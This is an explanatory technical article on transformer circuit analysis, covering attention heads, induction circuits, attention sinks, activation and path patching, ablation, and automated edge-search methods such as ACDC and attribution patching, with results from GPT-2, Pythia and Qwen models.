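# Path Patching and Attention Sinks in Transformer Circuit Analysis

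## Attention heads, circuits and edges

Path patching is an experiment that tests whether one part of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes information to another part in a way that matters for the model's prediction. Attention sinks are positions in the input, usually the very first, on which many parts of the network place most of their attention regardless of the text. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs by studying its internal components. A researcher who traces a behaviour through a transformer has to decide which connections carry it. Sinks complicate that decision because a transformer moves information between positions in the text only through attention.

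### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text.

Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding. From then on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which the layers of the model change only by adding to it. A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP transforms the vector at one position without reference to any other; the heads carry information between positions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after $L$ layers as a plain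 sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that analysts can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream and never affect each other.

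### How an attention head works

At each position $t$ a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The head compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $s$, and the result decides how much of the value at $s$ moves to $t$. With $d$ for the number of dimensions in the head, the attention weight is

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } s \le t, \qquad A_{t,s}=0 \quad \text{for } s>t.$$

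The head then adds $W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$ to the residual stream at $t$, where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix.

The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The fraction is the softmax function, whose denominator makes the weights in each row (one row per query position) sum to one. A head must therefore distribute a full unit of weight even when no key matches the query.

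Elhage and colleagues point out that, in the formula, queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values and $W_O$ separately determine what it moves from there. A head can put nearly all its attention weight on one position and still move almost nothing if the value vector there is small.

### Two meanings of "edge"

Every component reads from a shared residual stream and adds to it, so one can draw the model as a directed graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component reads what another wrote to the stream. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task.

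The full graph is dense even in a small model. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads. It therefore has 9,504 pairs of an earlier-layer head and a later-layer head, or 28,512 possible edges if the later head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. The architecture allows all of these edges, but that isn't evidence that the model uses any particular one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) includes only 26 of the 144 heads in its account of how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary".

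Some authors use the same word but draw a different graph. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), the nodes are token positions and the connections are the attention links between them. The first token is an extreme case because every later position can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. The causal mask therefore prevents later text from altering the first position. The paper concludes that attention never updates the first token, which is slightly too strong. The first row of the attention matrix still has a weight of 1 on the token itself, so each head adds a transformed copy of that token's own value.

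From here on, "edge" means a connection between components, and "attention link" means a connection between positions. The two are easy to confuse because Wang and colleagues, for instance, list attention among the interactions that count as edges. An edge runs through the residual stream at a single position, where the sender writes and the receiver reads. Information moves between positions only inside a head.

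### The induction circuit

The standard example of a circuit completes a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later occurs again:

A B … A

If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, B is a good guess for the next token when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens make the test stringent because the model cannot use its knowledge of which words usually go together.

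No head can do this alone in the first layer, where the key at B contains information about B only, and nothing in it marks B as the token that came after A. The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one step back and writes information about A into the residual stream.
2. The induction head computes its key at that position from the updated stream, so the key now encodes "A came before this".
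3. At the second A, the induction head's query encodes A. It matches the key at B, and most of the attention weight goes there.
4. The value at B carries the identity of B, and the head's output raises the logit for B.

The circuit contains two attention links, from B back to the first A and from the second A back to B. The edge between the two heads lies at the position of B, where the previous-token head is the sender and the induction head's key is the input that receives. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition. In symbols, the induction head's matching score includes a term

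$$x_A^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, (W_O W_V)_{\text{prev}}\; x_A$$

in which $x_A$ is the embedding of A, once as the current token and once as the token that the previous-token head copied forward.

An earlier head can also feed a later one through Q-composition or V-composition. Q-composition would occur in this circuit if some head wrote extra context at the second A, such as the token before it, so that the induction head could match on two tokens instead of one. Wang and colleagues found a clear example in GPT-2 small, where certain heads write into the queries of the heads that output a name, making those heads attend less to the name that occurs twice. V-composition changes the information that the later head moves. If an earlier head had altered the content at B, the induction head would carry the altered content to the end of the text, and the pair would behave like one "virtual" head whose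 attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. Elhage and colleagues found that such pairs contributed little in their two-layer model, though they expected them to matter more in larger models.

They also estimated composition from the weights alone, by multiplying the sender's output matrices with the receiver's input matrices and taking the relative size of the product. A software bug distorted the diagram they first published. The corrected version keeps the strong link between the previous-token head and the induction heads, and adds a second sender, a head that attends to the last several tokens, which two of the induction heads also rely on. Even when correct, this calculation measures only how well suited a receiver's weights are to reading a sender's output. Experiments are needed to determine whether the receiver uses that output on a given text.

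Induction in large models is more complicated than two heads acting in sequence. Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning as causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found another type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts and works in parallel with the token-by-token type. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

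### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value from another run of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt that names the Colosseum. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt, stores its activations, and runs it on the corrupted prompt. The experimenter then runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its stored clean value. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

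Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether a component suffices to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two are not symmetric. If a model has two redundant heads, noising just one changes nothing, while denoising just one restores the answer.

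The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. On the name task Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to rating "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect of a patch as

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

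so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this metric because logits add up across components much as the residual stream does, and because it ignores anything that raises both answers equally. It has a weakness too: a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and pass for a recovery.

Patching can reveal only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. To test the induction circuit, the clean prompt could be "A B … C D … A", where the right answer is B, and the corrupted prompt "C B … A D … A", where the right answer is D. The previous-token head's outputs at B and at D differ between these prompts, so restoring its clean output should bring the answer back to B. If the prompts were instead "A B … A" and "A D … A", the right answer would still change, but the head would write "A came before this" at the second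 token in both. Patching the head would then show no effect, even though the circuit cannot work without it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and its three common forms differ in what they put in its place:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a built-in constant.
- Mean ablation inserts the average over a reference dataset, which erases what varies across that dataset and keeps what is common to it. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over the original prompts would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice.
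- Resample ablation inserts the value from another prompt. With a matched corrupted prompt it is the same operation as noising.

All these interventions change a component's output for every later component that reads it. Path patching changes the output only along chosen paths, so it can test a single edge.

### When the first token takes the weight

An attention map displays a head's weights as a grid, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position that it can attend to. These are invented weights for an idealised induction head:

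| Attending position | START | A | B | C | A (again) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 1.00 | | | | |
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | | | |
| B | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.05 | | |
| C | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | |
| A (again) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Until a token repeats, the head has nothing to match and puts its attention weight on the first position. Elhage and colleagues observed this in their trained induction heads, which attend to the first token and "do nothing" when there is no match. In the last row, the same head performs induction. Its attention map, averaged over many sentences with few repeated tokens, would show little except the first column.

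In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) averaged the attention scores of Meta's Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the bottom two layers, the heads favoured recent tokens. In all the layers above, every head attended heavily to the first token, which shows up as a vertical stripe on the attention map. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that this first token need not be a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Xiao and colleagues attribute the stripe to the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put unneeded weight somewhere, and every token can attend to the first position.

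Such a map does not show whether the head takes part in a circuit, because it records where the weight goes but not how much the head moves or whether any later component reads it. Elhage and colleagues report that value vectors at these resting positions are small, so little moves even when the weight is near one. The map is also consistent with both accounts of the sink reviewed in *BOS Summary* (2026): one treats it as an implicit "no-op", an operation that changes nothing, and the newer one holds that the first token carries structured information about the whole input.

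## How path patching isolates one connection

Path patching tests whether a later component uses a head's output, which an attention map can't show. It changes the head's output for that component only. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to trace the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, working backwards from the logits.

### The four runs

The experiment needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a sender head and a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Wang and colleagues made each corrupted prompt by replacing the names in a clean prompt with three random, unrelated names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which the two prompts are more similar. Only the giver's name changes, which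 switches the right answer from Matthew to Robert.

The model then runs four times:

1. Clean run: process the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Corrupted run: do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Isolation run: process the clean prompt again, giving the sender its corrupted output and holding every other head at its stored clean output. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations, and save the value that reaches the receiver.
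4. Measurement run: process the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual. Read the logit difference.

The heads need to be frozen only in the isolation run. Otherwise, the sender's corrupted output would change the output of any head between the sender and the receiver, and that change would be passed on too. In the measurement run, the sender has its clean value again, so the heads in between compute their clean values without being frozen, and the change enters the model at the receiver. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the measurement run only converts the saved state into logits.

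The MLPs stay unfrozen, so a route from the sender through an MLP to the receiver counts as direct. Wang and colleagues made this choice because they were studying attention heads. To separate this route from the one that bypasses the MLP, an experimenter has to treat the MLP as a separate component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) does this for a one-layer model, patching each route separately to measure the attention layer's direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through the MLP.

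Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They first made the final residual stream the receiver. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so those two normally work against the right answer. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to names and copy them. Wang and colleagues next made these heads' queries the receiver, and so identified the four heads that turn the name-copying heads' attention away from the repeated name: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

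### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a sender affects the logit difference only through one receiver, and every step is linear. A change of 1 in the sender's output reaches the receiver directly with weight 0.5. It also reaches an intermediate head with weight 0.8, and that head passes its change to the receiver with weight 0.5, which adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Activation patching includes both routes and gives 0.9. Path patching freezes the intermediate head and gives 0.5. If the intermediate component were an MLP, Wang and colleagues' procedure would also give 0.9.

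If the indirect route had a weight of −0.5, activation patching would measure zero effect even though both routes carry information. Heimersheim and Nanda give another case that activation patching can't resolve. Component A may affect C only through B, or it may affect C directly while B also reads from A. Patching whole components gives the same result for both, whereas path patching finds a direct connection from A to C only in the second. They recommend starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and using path patching last, to determine which of the components already found interact.

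In the linear example, the effects along the two routes add up to the total effect. A transformer is not linear, because softmax and layer normalisation rescale their inputs and a head multiplies attention weights by values. Let $z$ be the change that reaches the receiver, and $F(z)$ the resulting change in the metric.

| Response | Direct route alone ($z=0.5$) | Indirect route alone ($z=0.4$) | Both ($z=0.9$) |
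|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $F(z)=z$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Saturating, $F(z)=\min(z, 0.6)$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Squared, $F(z)=z^2$ | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

If the response saturates, the routes' separate effects add up to more than the total, and if it is squared, they add up to less. In either case, a route has no fixed share of the behaviour, because its effect depends on what the other routes carry.

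In GPT-2 small, attention heads can have a large direct effect on the logits even though knocking them out barely changes the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-copying heads and let the rest of the model respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Path patching to the logits holds those backup heads at their clean outputs, so it measures a head's direct contribution without the compensation.

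### Unrolling the graph into a tree

The procedure of Wang and colleagues tests one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from the input to the output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

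The input appears four times because there are four paths through the network. Numbering each appearance turns the function into one with four separate inputs:

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If every slot contains the same text, the output matches the original model's. To corrupt only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, the experimenter puts the corrupted text in $x_3$ and the clean text in every other slot. This amounts to copying each component whose output is used in several places, so that each use has its own copy and the graph becomes a tree.

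The number of paths through a transformer grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives 26 choices per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers, without counting token positions or the distinction between queries, keys and values.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the paths that matter. The experimenter feeds the corrupted text to every path *not* on the list and checks how far the output moves. A complete list would leave the output unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues express the result as

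$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean change in output under the hypothesis}}{\text{mean change when no path under study matters}}$$

All the unlisted paths receive the same corrupted text. Suppose $f_0$ cancels its input, so that $f_0(x) \approx -x$ on the texts in question. Corrupting only $x$ or only $f_0(x)$ changes their sum, but corrupting both with the same text leaves the sum near zero. The pair can then count as unimportant, though only for texts on which the cancellation holds.

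### Testing the induction circuit

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to the two-head induction circuit. Their model had two attention layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They inspected its attention maps and identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts as data and took the corrupted inputs from other texts in the same collection.

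The measured output was the loss at each token, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Corrupting every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, which set the zero point of the scale. Changes are averaged as absolute values, so tokens on which the patched model does better don't cancel out those on which it does worse.

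The initial hypothesis was the standard account of induction heads, in which their values depend only on the token at B, their queries only on the current token, and their keys only on what the previous-token head wrote. Imposing one restriction at a time explained 64.1% of the effect for values, 48.7% for queries and 53.3% for keys. Imposing all three together explained 28.2%.

| Paths added to the hypothesis | Proportion explained |
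|---|---|
| None (the textbook circuit) | 28.2% |
| Paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
| Paths from a window of three recent tokens into queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Paths that let head 1.5 recognise the token it is about to copy | 73.5% |

Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and write a transformed copy of the token there. The induction heads evidently read these copies as well as the original embedding, since adding the paths raised the figure to 86.2% for values and 72.6% for queries. The figure for keys barely improved, which led Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens. Using its output, an induction head can match on two or three tokens instead of one.

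To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual texts and marked the tokens on which the patched model did worse than the original. Many of these tokens were repeated names. They proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning it raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding token matches. Consistent with this, the hypothesis without parroting left a larger average error on less common tokens that had already appeared in the text (0.777, against 1.444 when no path counted) than on tokens where induction helps (0.219, against 0.907).

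The textbook circuit thus covers under a third of what two induction heads do, even in a model small enough to make the circuit easy to see, and the refined hypothesis still misses about a quarter. Even a perfect score would show only that the listed paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where any list containing more than half of them scores 100%, even if it omits others that the model also uses.

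### Patching an edge and patching a path

"Path patching" can refer to two kinds of operation, which can give different results. Barez and colleagues use the term for an operation on one edge. *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post that accompanies the AutoCircuit software library, calls that operation "edge patching" and reserves "path patching" for operations on the tree.

To patch an edge, the experimenter changes the receiver's input from the sender and lets the change propagate through everything after the receiver. In a model with one attention layer followed by an MLP, patching the edge from a head to the MLP is the same as patching the path from the input through the head and the MLP to the output, because no other path uses that edge. With a second attention layer, the two interventions differ. For example, if the path of interest runs from head 0.0 through the MLP and then head 1.0 to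 the output, patching the edge from head 0.0 to the MLP also changes what the MLP sends to head 1.1 and directly to the output.

Edge patching can still isolate this path if the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and restores clean values on every edge outside the path. The MLP then passes its altered output to head 1.0 alone. This works whenever each component needs only one version of its input. It fails for a pair of paths such as these:

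- head 0.0 → MLP → head 1.0 → output
- head 0.1 → MLP → head 1.1 → output

Head 1.0 should receive the MLP's output when head 0.0 is corrupted, and head 1.1 should receive the MLP's output when head 0.1 is corrupted. Computing the MLP once can't produce both outputs, so the test requires two copies of the MLP, as in the tree.

The procedure of Wang and colleagues lies between the two operations. It patches the direct route from sender to receiver and any routes that pass only through MLPs, then lets the change in the receiver affect all later components. In an attention-only model, this procedure is the same as ordinary edge patching.

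Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score one complete path at a time. They compute the change in the sender's message, pass it through the next component, subtract that component's original output, and send only the difference onwards:

$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

The method repeats this step until it reaches the logits, so no other path contributes. Because testing every path is impractical, the search works backwards from the output and extends only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges.

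### Queries, keys and values

A path patching experiment must specify the sender, the receiving head, and which of that head's three inputs to patch, because the head reads them at different positions. In the induction circuit, the sender's output reaches the induction head through its key at B, so patching the head's query at the second A would test a different connection. Wang and colleagues patched both inputs in GPT-2 small. Two heads that attend mainly to the previous token, 2.2 and 4.11, affected the answer through the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". Patching into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

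The sign of a sender's effect can also differ between connections. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 detect repeated names and feed heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which steer attention away from the repeated name. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the receiving heads' values and work against it through the receiving heads' keys. Patching a sender's whole output would combine the two effects.

Every head in GPT-2 has its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) lists 8 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer for Google's Gemma 2-2B, and 32 and 8 for both Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3-4B. Each key-value head therefore serves two query heads in the Gemma model and four in the Llama and Qwen models.

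In such a model, "the key of this head" is ambiguous. Replacing the shared key changes the attention of every query head in the group, so a drop in the logit difference shows that the sender affects the group but not which head uses the sender's output. An experimenter can instead give each query head its own copy of the key and replace one copy. TransformerLens, the software library that Wessel used, already creates a separate key and value matrix for each query head so that heads are numbered uniformly across models. Replacing one copy tests one head, but it can miss a connection that matters if the other heads in the group still use the clean key and perform the same function. The effects of replacing each copy separately also may not add up to the effect of replacing the shared key. Results for key or value edges in these models are hard to interpret unless experimenters state which version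 they patched.

### Searching every edge

Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC, for automatic circuit discovery. As Barez and colleagues describe it, ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the activation on each edge with a reference value and measures the resulting change in a metric $M$:

$$s_{ij}(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x \text{ with edge } i \to j \text{ replaced})\big)$$

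If $|s_{ij}|$ is below a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge and goes on to the edges that feed the sender.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) uses a related procedure that prunes components before edges, which leaves far fewer edges to test. For example, if the remaining components reach 85% of the full model's performance and the threshold is 80%, the procedure removes an edge when the circuit stays above 80% without it. The order of testing can matter in a procedure like this because, when two edges are redundant, the search can remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other.

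Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* summarizes how Conmy and colleagues tested the ACDC algorithm. They measured how well it recovered circuits that other researchers had found by manual patching, and also tested it on a new induction task. They compared it with two methods for choosing model components, one that trains a mask over them and one that scores heads by their gradients. Agreement with manual circuits is useful evidence, but those circuits came from similar interventions and have the same limitations.

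The main practical obstacle is compute, since each patch requires at least one run of the model. *Attribution Patching*, a post on an alternative that needs less compute, notes that this soon becomes impractical for connections between pairs of heads. *How To Do Patching Fast* reduces the overhead by storing all the senders' outputs together. Because the residual stream is a sum, the software can then add the difference between the corrupted and current outputs at the receiver for whichever edges the experimenter has switched on.

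Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply it to edges. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score is

$$g(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}})^\top \, \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the sender's output and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply the scores for all edges. The estimate is exact for a linear response. For the squared response in the table above it is zero, since $z^2$ has no slope at $z=0$, and attention that is nearly all on one position can cause a similar failure. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes an extension by Hanna and colleagues that integrates gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful to the model.

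Brunello and colleagues list results for these methods on the name task from a public benchmark. The figures below are distances between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 |
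| Complete paths (IPE) | 0.02 | 0.57 |

On GPT-2, the methods get nearly the same benchmark scores. On Qwen2.5, the gradient estimates score higher than edge patching, the method they approximate. One possible explanation is that even exact scores for individual edges give little information about how the edges behave together. Brunello and colleagues attribute their poor result on Qwen2.5 to the model's larger number of layers, which left their search with too few candidate paths.

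### Edges at particular positions

Automated methods usually give each edge one score for the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors this causes. First, an edge with a strong positive effect at one position and a strong negative effect at another can get a total score near zero. Second, an edge with small effects at every position can outrank one that is decisive at a single token.

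Each error's effect was measured on the name task in GPT-2 small by ranking edges with and without it. Allowing cancellation across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was run on different subsets of the data. Overrating weak but widespread edges changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% across data subsets.

The method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores each attention link with three tests, one each for the query, key and value. To test a key, it replaces the key at one position, recalculates the softmax and the head's output, and uses a gradient only to estimate how that output affects the metric. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year so that it is later than a given one, position-specific circuits matched the model about as well as ordinary circuits while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

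Averaging over prompts is harder when the analysis treats token positions separately, because the seventh token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Wang and colleagues chose five positions that each had the same role in every sentence, such as the first mention of the subject and the token after it. Haklay and colleagues divided prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject of a sentence despite their different lengths. They used a language model to propose and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human labels. The method still adds up the scores of separate tokens within a span, so some scores can still cancel out, which the method was meant to prevent.

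### Pruning before patching

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, shorten the search by discarding heads before any path patching begins. Accelerated Path Patching relies on an existing pruning method called FLAP, which ranks heads by their weights and activations and needs only a few runs of the model. FLAP alone tends to discard heads that become active only for a particular task, so Andersen and colleagues added a contrastive version that scores a head by the difference between its clean and corrupted activations:

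$$\tilde{S} = |W| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}} \rVert_2$$

This version has the opposite weakness, since a head that behaves the same on both prompts scores near zero even if the task depends on it. Accelerated Path Patching therefore keeps every head that either version selects and runs automated path patching on those heads. It covers only attention heads, not MLPs.

Andersen and colleagues tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Pruning removed between 56% and 74% of the heads. The abstract gives 56% as the average, but it is the minimum in the detailed results. The whole procedure needed 2.45 to 8.33 times less computation than ordinary path patching in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 4.11 to 14.87 times less in the two larger models.

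To measure what this cost in accuracy, they set every head outside a circuit to its corrupted value and recorded how much of the original logit difference remained. The reported averages are 76.0% for ordinary path patching and 70.4% for the accelerated version, although the individual results printed side by side give 74.6% for the ordinary method. The average hides large differences:

| Model and task | Heads, ordinary | Heads, accelerated | Performance, ordinary | Performance, accelerated | Ordinary circuit's heads recovered |
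|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, induction | 22 | 16 | 93.4% | 90.4% | 68% |
| GPT-2 large, names | 193 | 92 | 92.6% | 68.3% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, pronouns | 25 | 33 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 125 | 126 | 68.7% | 76.9% | 48% |

A head lost in pruning can't return at the patching stage, which limits how much of the ordinary circuit the accelerated method can recover. But low overlap doesn't always mean a worse circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accelerated search found fewer than half of the ordinary circuit's heads for the pronoun task, yet its circuit restored more of the logit difference than the ordinary circuit did. Andersen and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 small on a task of completing Python documentation, where a pruned circuit of 52 heads restored 69.4%, compared with 64.6% for the path-patching circuit of 46 heads. They conclude that the path-patching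 circuit may not be the only one, or the smallest, that accounts for the behaviour.

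## What counts as a live edge

The score that ACDC computes for each edge also provides a way to define a live edge:

$$s(e) = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with edge } e \text{ replaced})$$

As before, $M$ is the metric. Barez and colleagues define the same quantity for whole components and average it over the prompts that elicit a behaviour. An edge with a positive score supports the behaviour, and one with a negative score works against it, as the edges from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the logits do in GPT-2 small. An edge is live if its score is larger in magnitude than the score of a control on the same prompts with the same kind of replacement.

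"Live" is not a settled technical term. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) uses it for a circuit extracted from a single run of the model, where the edges are attention links between positions. Researchers who use ACDC usually describe edges as kept or pruned by the search.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) represents an edge as a triple $(A_j, A_i, z)$, where component $A_i$ takes the output of $A_j$ as its $z$-th input. Ablating the edge replaces only that input with some other value $a$.

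### Four choices behind the verdict

An edge's score depends on the prompts, the replacement and the metric, and whether the edge counts as live also depends on a threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, searched for copying circuits in five of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each clean prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the target. The corrupted prompt replaced the repeated five words with random ones. Each ablated edge carried the sender's output from the corrupted prompt. The metric was the KL divergence at the last position, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values. ACDC's threshold $\tau$ ranged from 0.00025 to 0.0016 depending on the model.

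The list of live edges depends on the threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001, and moving one step from the chosen value changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three. At least half the edges in the larger circuit are therefore live at one setting but not at the next. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis and need calibration by experiment.

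A threshold for single edges also doesn't limit the combined effect of the edges it discards. In the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to choose the thresholds, each removal barely changed the output, but thousands of removals together produced divergences between 0.24 and 0.50, roughly 150 to 1,150 times $\tau$.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. In the induction example, corrupting "A B … A" to "A D … A" hides the previous-token head completely, while exchanging A and C exposes it. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) summarises similar earlier findings that different corruptions recover different components and that a circuit found with one sentence template doesn't always carry over to paraphrases.

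### The inference

Someone who reports a live edge relies on four premises:

1. The experiment changed this edge and nothing else.
2. The replacement is a fair counterfactual, which differs from the original value in the information at issue and is otherwise ordinary.
3. The metric tracks the behaviour.
4. The effect exceeds that of a matched control.

If all four are true, the edge matters for that behaviour on those prompts.

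### Changing one edge and nothing else

The first premise can fail because of a coding error. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end and multiplies the result by one projection matrix, which mixes them. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program that was supposed to zero one head. The program overwrote a head-sized slice of the attention block's output after the projection, when every number in the slice already included contributions from all the heads. The correct version zeroes the head's slice before the projection.

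Huang compared the two versions on a copying task in GPT-2 small, with prompts of the form "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3". Across the model's 144 heads, the two versions' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. So the faulty version gave essentially no information about the heads it named.

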